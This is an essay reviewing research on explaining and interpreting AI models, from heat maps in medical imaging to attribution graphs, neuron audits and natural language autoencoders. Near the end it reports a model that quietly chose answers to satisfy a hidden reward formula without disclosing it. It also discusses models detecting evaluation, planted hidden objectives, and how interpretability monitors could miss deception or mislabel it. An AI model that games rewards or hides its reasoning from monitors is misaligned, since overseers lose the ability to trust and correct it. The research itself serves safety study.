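When an AI highlights words in a film review to explain its label, the highlights can look sensible even though the label is wrong. For example, if a review praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible, the AI may highlight the praise and label the review positive. An AI may also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and then the user either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

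Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, and five successes is a small sample. Still, their theory fits the evidence well, and Microsoft has adopted it in design guidance. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* uses the maze as an example and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them with real users.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, however the AI found the path. So the explanations that help users most support the output claim for one answer, but may reveal nothing about how the system works. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions, and think that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging.

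### The dispute over medical AI

The disagreement about post-hoc explanations is sharpest in medicine. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, that gain is about seven more correct readings out of 875.

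Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations can be useful without reproducing a system's reasoning. Doctors already rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match how those experts reached their judgments either. They therefore don't think Rudin's objection that such explanations must be wrong somewhere is decisive. They concede that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal spurious cues and can encourage overreliance. To reduce overreliance, they suggest making doctors record their own judgment, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the AI's recommendation.

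Hatherley and colleagues base their case mainly on studies of users. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than with the black-box system alone. The radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance, and Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

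Two of these studies are also in Fok and Weld's table. Vasconcelos and colleagues' is the maze experiment, so it is evidence for explanations that people can check, but not much evidence about heat maps in general. The table lists Wang and Yin's among the studies in which the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. Both readings of that study can be correct, because people might learn to predict a model without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The lung result may also fit Fok and Weld's theory, since a heat map can direct a radiologist to a spot, which the radiologist then examines. The result would then be good evidence for using heat maps in this task, but poor evidence that they show how the network works.

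Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want to replace post-hoc explanation instead of improving it. They propose verification-focused interactive AI, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain what happens inside it. Part of their evidence is Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, and the interactive kind, which did most to help users understand the AI, was the least common. These findings describe the tools that developers had built by 2021, and they support building more interactive ones at least as well as they support giving up on explanation. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that current tools are useful for debugging.

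Others want models that people can interpret without a separate explanation. Such models have long existed for tables of facts, and one of them exposed the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data, but language is much harder. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) acknowledges that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and proposes using a separate model to make the decision. In a system that decides who is eligible for a benefit, the language model would only extract facts from an application, such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then reason from those facts, and an applicant could challenge a particular link. Leonelli offers an argument and a worked scenario, not an experiment, and says that the step from language to variables is unsolved. If the language model misread the applicant's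 income, the decision could be wrong even if the reasoning after that was flawless.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have built something closer to a general replacement. The senior member of this team, from the company Guide Labs, is Julius Adebayo, who led both the randomisation tests and the study of planted cues. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output, so that the score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

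score = contributions of known concepts + remainder

The team labelled more than a trillion word fragments of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Users can turn a concept up or down and see the effect on the output. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller training runs, the performance penalty from adding the concepts stayed roughly constant as computing power grew, while measures of interpretability improved.

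These results are good evidence against the common assumption that an interpretable language model must be a weak one. The sum is also faithful by construction, unlike a heat map. But it starts from the concepts, and an ordinary transformer still works out which concepts are present. The remainder also has no labels. Benchmark scores do not show whether a doctor who used such a model would catch more of its mistakes, which is the kind of evidence that Hatherley and colleagues rely on.

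### Suspected and unsuspected faults

An explanation can lead someone to suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag, but they don't need one to check. They can easily paste the tag onto 100 untagged X-rays and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues did essentially this to confirm that their planted cues had worked.

Whether it does so depends partly on luck. Suppose that 1% of X-rays carry the tag, and an engineer inspects the maps of X-rays chosen at random. The engineer would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the tag at least once, by the 3/n rule for testing software. The engineer would also have to notice the highlighted tag and realise that it shouldn't matter. If the misleading cue were a blurred background instead of a tag, even 300 maps might not help.

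Ruling out every such cue is much harder, because each check covers only the cue that someone thought of. According to *Mask of Truth*, methods for finding biases in medical imaging models often look for a single type of bias and rely on people already knowing about it. A network that passes the test for hospital tags could still depend on the type of scanner, as one hip-fracture model did. If a cue never appears in the images that people inspect, such as a trigger that someone deliberately kept out of them, even accurate heat maps of those images will not highlight it.

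## Changing a model's internals to test an explanation

Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray tests an explanation by changing the network's input. An intervention changes the numbers inside the network instead.

Suppose that one number inside the pneumonia network is always high for patients with asthma. The network might use this number to lower their risk scores, or the later layers might not use it and lower the scores because of wheezing instead. Looking at more patients may not settle the question, because asthma, wheezing and low scores tend to go together. Researchers can instead run the network on a patient without asthma, set the number to the value it has for asthmatics, and leave everything else alone. If the network uses the number to lower risk scores, the patient's score should fall.

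An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because the predicted effect can fail to appear. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe intervention as the usual method of verification for most of the field's short history. They stress that the test is separate from the explanation, so the explanation's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result.

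### Finding something to change

Researchers first need to know which numbers to change, and single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
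|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Soup | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one concept is present at a time, the two numbers together identify it. But neuron 1 alone can't distinguish rabbits from soup.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

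The entries d₁, d₂ and so on stay the same for every input, while the amounts f₁, f₂ and so on vary and are nearly all zero. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few entries at once. This objective doesn't require the entries to mean anything to people. After training, a person or another model labels each entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

Both steps introduce errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that running a language model on the rebuilt activations usually made it perform as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Labels can also be wrong, even in simple cases. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at first thought one component represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

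An SAE describes one state at a time, but not how one state leads to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which learns to imitate the calculations of a model's neurons using components, called features, that are more often readable. They then replaced the neurons with the transcoder to get a substitute model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

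For a given prompt, the team can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Each arrow has a strength:

strength = activity of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. People then group related features by hand.

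### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin that it had memorised from similar sentences.

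In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had arrows directly from Dallas to Austin.

The two-step route was still only a hypothesis, so the team tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original model. They had chosen and labeled the groups beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named another state's capital. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

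They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have changed the answer. A random disturbance might have changed it, but would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. This precision matters because, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*, a model will respond to any edit that is strong enough. Lindsey and colleagues did need stronger edits for some other swaps, where the replacement was not a US state.

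This is good evidence for the process claim on one prompt, since the model has a step that represents Texas and affects the answer. It doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, and the graph suggests that the model also used another route.

### Why the graphs are incomplete

The graph describes the substitute model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best substitute for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next word fragment as the original only half the time, on text that the original continued correctly but without great confidence. To study a particular prompt, the team copies the original's attention patterns into the substitute and adds corrections that make its outputs match exactly, but the two models can still produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

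They checked for this by making the same changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew over further layers. Šekrst and Geld observe that the Dallas experiment reduces this problem because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. Some of the problem remains because the features the team changed belonged to the transcoder.

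The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other parts but have no explanation themselves. For the 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to the parts that mattered came from features or the prompt instead of errors. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error. On one scrambled request for malicious code, which Claude refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

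The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one position to another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

A step can also be missing from a graph because the dictionary has no feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the other poems or the transcoder had failed to capture the plans. Similarly, if a graph contains no sign of deception, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the deception.

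Interventions that have no effect are hard to interpret too. If a model has two routes to an answer, suppressing either one might change nothing, even though the model normally uses both. A later part of the network may also take over when an earlier part stops working. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still understand how the model recalled it. But testing one neuron at a time could have missed most of them.

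Finally, each graph covers one prompt and takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, plus time for checking. Anthropic puts the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are among the successes. At two hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a working year and might yield insight into about 250.

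### Ruling out other causes

An intervention can show that one mechanism contributes to an answer without ruling out others. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to put chocolate in recipes even where it didn't belong. When they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features associated with its trained biases changed the answer to "vegetables", so those features contributed to the original answer. But several routes that didn't use those features pushed the model towards chocolate more strongly.

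To test whether a mechanism is enough by itself, researchers can ablate, or remove, everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. OpenAI's researchers did this with the small circuit that closes quotation marks. The result depends on whether researchers replace the removed parts with zeros, their average values, or values from another prompt.

Causal scrubbing does the last of these systematically. It replaces each value with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. In the Dallas example, researchers could replace the Texas features' values with values from a prompt about Houston, and replace everything outside the proposed mechanism with values from unrelated prompts. If the model stopped answering "Austin", the explanation would be missing something. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues showing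 that scores from ablation tests can change a lot with seemingly minor details of how researchers remove parts of a model.

An explanation can pass an ablation test even if it leaves out parts that affect the answer. Suppose two parts outside the proposed mechanism add 5 and −5 to the score for an answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the explanation passes, but on another input only one of them might be active. A stricter test would remove the parts outside the mechanism in every possible combination, but 40 parts have about a trillion combinations.

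Oskin ran a large ablation test on a model with the same design as GPT-2 small. On average, 53 components accounted for 90% of the score for a predicted word fragment, and eight were enough to produce that fragment when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. Eight random components did not produce it for any of the 115 predictions tested. In twelve models that other people had trained, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the number of components needed ranged from two to 16.

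These sets are surprisingly small, but they are not complete explanations. The rest of the network still ran normally at earlier positions in the text, and the eight components could use the results. When Oskin traced everything a prediction depended on, it came to 1 to 3% of the model. The test also measured only whether the model chose the same next fragment, and the model's probabilities could change without changing that choice.

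### Taking the weights apart

Another way to avoid a substitute model is to divide up the original network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece responds to one activation pattern, v, and writes another, u. A correction term makes the total equal the original weights. Training then optimizes the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input and the others can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination.

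Since nobody can try every combination, an automatic search looks for the most damaging ones, and training adjusts the pieces to withstand them. This addresses the problem of parts that cancel out, because the search can remove the 5 and keep the −5. But a search that finds no damaging combination doesn't prove that none exists.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They could follow computations spread across several attention heads, which the attribution graphs for Claude leave out. They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the effect was predictable. Such an edit is a demanding test of how well researchers understand the weights themselves, but the model is tiny by current standards.

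Oskin edited weights too, by writing a new association into one spare component. The target word rose from 578th to first in the model's predictions, while the model's average error on other text rose by only a quarter of a percent. Understanding the existing components was harder. Oskin could name what the components write in close to half of each model, but about three-quarters of what drives a component matched no category of words.

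A successful edit also doesn't prove that the old mechanism is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of them seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### The claim that the black box is easier to open

*AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, 2026), published in November 2026 by the South African news site TechCentral, covers a claim that AI's inner workings are easier to understand than people had feared. It also reports that South African experts considered the findings unverified. The claim almost certainly comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

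The essay argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share. If this is typical, people can study neurons directly without first using an SAE to untangle them.

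For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves, and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the count includes.

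*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each word fragment to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. To test a description, they removed the neuron's activity, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activity that another model had simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A wrong description should repair little, so this is better evidence than a label that only sounds right. But the result applies to a neuron's strong activity, and the descriptions of weak activity are less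 precise.

Other researchers have independently found neurons more useful than expected. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Arora and colleagues, who found that circuits of ordinary neurons explained subject–verb agreement about as compactly and faithfully as circuits of SAE components. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, was active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases.

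But even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word fragment to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, someone would need more than three days to go through those the largest model needed for a single word fragment. The 92.2% figure also left out a group of neurons that is always on. Counting that group, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

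Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar point, calling the work interesting but saying that approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding the whole network (商傳媒, *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性*, 2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's description seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, but those measurements don't contradict Hilton's estimate.

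Average error is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If an approximation failed completely on one word fragment in a million, the average would hardly change. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data.

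### Whether interventions can provide assurance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability could become something like a brain scan for AI models, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Nanda argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably detect deception, because the methods miss too much and nobody can be sure what they have missed. Nanda favors using them as one safeguard among several.

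Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are optimistic about closing the gaps but cautious about what they can do now. They write that if their methods found no problems, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance is still

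(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

An inspection that found such mechanisms 99% of the time would reduce it to about 0.1%.

Amodei and Nanda disagree largely about how high the detection rate can get and whether anyone could measure it. Attribution graphs gave insight on a quarter of prompts, but that isn't a detection rate, because a dangerous mechanism might be easier or harder to see than an ordinary one, or might be inactive on every prompt the researchers chose. The more readable neurons of 2026 support Amodei's view, because AI agents can now do much of the labelling that used to take people hours. But neither Tigges and colleagues nor Bushnaq and colleagues has shown that their methods would find a dangerous mechanism nobody had suspected. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models whose dangerous mechanisms someone already knows.

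## Language models trained to describe a model's internal state

An intervention can test a claim about what part of a network does, but someone has to come up with the claim first. Doing so with an attribution graph can take hours for a single prompt. A newer approach is to train a language model to read an activation and describe it in English.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. It is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and add the activation to the oracle's own internal state at that position. They can then ask, for example, "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" and get an answer in ordinary text.

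*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that developers train oracles on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came just before the activation. Questions about what a model plans or believes have no known answers, so an oracle has to generalise to them from easier questions. Oracles can sometimes generalise this way. Denamganaï cites Karvonen and colleagues, whose oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations.

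But a question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask an oracle whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, the oracle might answer yes because that sounds plausible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

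### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid the need for questions and answer keys. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record the activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
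2. They put h into the verbaliser's prompt, in a place where the numbers representing a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets about it.
3. The reconstructor reads the snippets and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. It has only the original model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a simple learned formula.

Training tries to minimise the reconstruction error, or loss:

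L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the two activations, after scaling them to length 1. To make the error easier to interpret, researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The team's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

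Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude guesses the summaries from the text without seeing the activations, and the team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

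Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbaliser writes descriptions of many activations, and each description earns a reward of essentially

−‖h − ĥ‖²

so the verbaliser learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to predict activations from the new descriptions.

This reward doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team also penalises the verbaliser for straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its earlier and current probabilities for each next word fragment. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the descriptions are fluent because of the warm start and the penalty, so their fluency is no evidence that they are accurate.

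NLAs also take a lot of computing power to train and run. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser then generates roughly 500 word fragments for each activation, so researchers can usually read only selected parts of a long transcript.

### The developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions had anything to do with the model's behaviour by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference, Δ:

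new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. The original second line compared the man's hunger to that of "a starving rabbit", and the new one compared it to that of "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several positions or layers, or the reconstructor may have captured it imperfectly.

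Adding "mouse" to the description might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and shifted the activation to match, odd answers became more common. A random shift had less effect. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of Opus 4.6.

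The team also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had learned a hidden code, such as passing information through the order of the snippets, which could make the text's apparent meaning irrelevant. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. This is good evidence that most of the information does not depend on exact wording.

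False claims were a bigger problem. In one example from Anthropic, an NLA produced the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers call this confabulation. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a work that was not in the passage. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

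The team had some reason to expect training to reduce confabulation, because removing a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, and the effect of removing a claim was too noisy to show whether that particular claim was true. All of these checks also concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up, unlike claims about the model's internal state.

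### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the list of words. If so, the verbaliser could replace the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and still get the same score.

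In the extreme case, every description could be false. Suppose a model has only two internal states, 1 when it is being honest and −1 when it is deceiving the user. An NLA describes each state with one word, but with the labels swapped:

| What the model is doing | h | Verbaliser writes | Reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being honest | 1 | "deceiving" | 1 |
| Deceiving the user | −1 | "honest" | −1 |

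The error is always zero, so the FVE is 1. An NLA with the right labels would get exactly the same score.

Denamganaï proves that the same is true of any reversible relabelling. If V is the verbaliser, R is the reconstructor and s swaps the labels, a new reconstructor can undo the swap before it does anything else:

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstructed activation is the same, and so is every score based on it, but a person reading the text would be misled.

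The paraphrase test might not detect this either. If someone replaced "deceiving" with "lying", a reconstructor that treats synonyms alike would still return 1. Paraphrasing can expose a code that depends on particular wording, but not one that consistently gives words the wrong meanings.

Training is unlikely to swap such basic labels if the warm start uses them correctly, since the penalty discourages large changes. But that protection depends on the quality of the summaries. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA for a small Qwen model on entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. According to Denamganaï, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start.

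A language model also judged few of the normal NLA's claims plausible, 21% after the warm start and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. The judge may have been too strict, but the comparison still supports Šekrst and Geld, because two NLAs that produced very different descriptions reconstructed activations almost equally well.

Denamganaï also cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. From this, Chalnev concluded that the round trip was working, but not that the descriptions were good.

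### What edits and outside evidence add

Editing a description can reveal errors that the reconstruction score misses. In the two-word example, an honest state is labelled "deceiving", so someone might change the label to "honest" and expect the model to become more honest. The reconstructor would return −1, and pushing the model in that direction would make it deceive the user, which would reveal that the labels were swapped. When changing "rabbit" to "mouse" produced a mouse, this was evidence that those words had their ordinary meanings in the NLA's descriptions.

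Šekrst and Geld accept that edited words can point to states that affect behaviour, but argue that this evidence comes from steering the model and watching what it does, and that the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. They also doubt that steering shows what kind of state is involved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the description in the number experiment captured the model's belief about its reward, but the same steering might also act on a representation of the instructions, or on a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. This distinction may not matter for predicting the next number, but it matters a lot for judging whether a model is knowingly gaming a test.

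Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from checking their descriptions against a model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

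In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

NLAs can produce good hypotheses, and some auditors have used them to uncover an objective that researchers had planted in a model. But Šekrst and Geld note that these hypotheses are hardest to confirm where NLAs would be most valuable. If a model in ordinary use has a hidden aim, there may be no faulty training data to find and no record of the true answer.

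As a partial example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether a model could suspect that it was being evaluated without saying so. They made test prompts more realistic and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. The NLA's mentions of testing generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

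They propose that NLAs separate claims about what a state does from details that identify it, and label those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. The tools for this test already exist, since the reconstructor can turn an edited claim into a change to the model's internal state. If editing a claim barely changes the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that claim. This seems a sensible minimum for safety work, especially as Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine models before release.

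### Telling true accounts from fluent false ones

Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions help a reader choose between similar accounts of a conversation. The test used publicly released NLAs for two open models, with 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of, for example, its topic or what the user wanted. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing a story about "reality-shifting" with one about time travel.

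Another language model read the NLA's description and chose an account. It sometimes did better than chance even with a description of the wrong conversation, perhaps because the altered accounts had something in common. Denamganaï therefore measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covered:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

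The scores for Qwen were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain for Gemma was about 25%. When the reader had the conversation itself instead of the NLA's description, the gain was 92 to 100%. The gain was 19% with an activation oracle for Gemma, which Denamganaï asked only to "Describe this text".

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the reader scored 0.857 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. We would expect this pattern from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

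Reading a conversation is enough to learn what it was about, so Denamganaï also tested whether NLAs could identify something the transcript doesn't show, namely whether a hint caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the switch. For comparison, Denamganaï gave the same kind of hint in favour of the answer the model had chosen without one. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted answer.

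The activations contained some of the missing information. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to activations from known cases, could partly distinguish the two situations. Its AUC on two sets of questions was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no method of reading the descriptions gained more than 8%.

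These were fairly small models, and Denamganaï read each activation at only one position, so descriptions at other positions might have mentioned the hint. Still, someone who saw no mention of a hint in these descriptions would have been wrong to conclude that the hint had no effect.

### Rewarding more accurate descriptions

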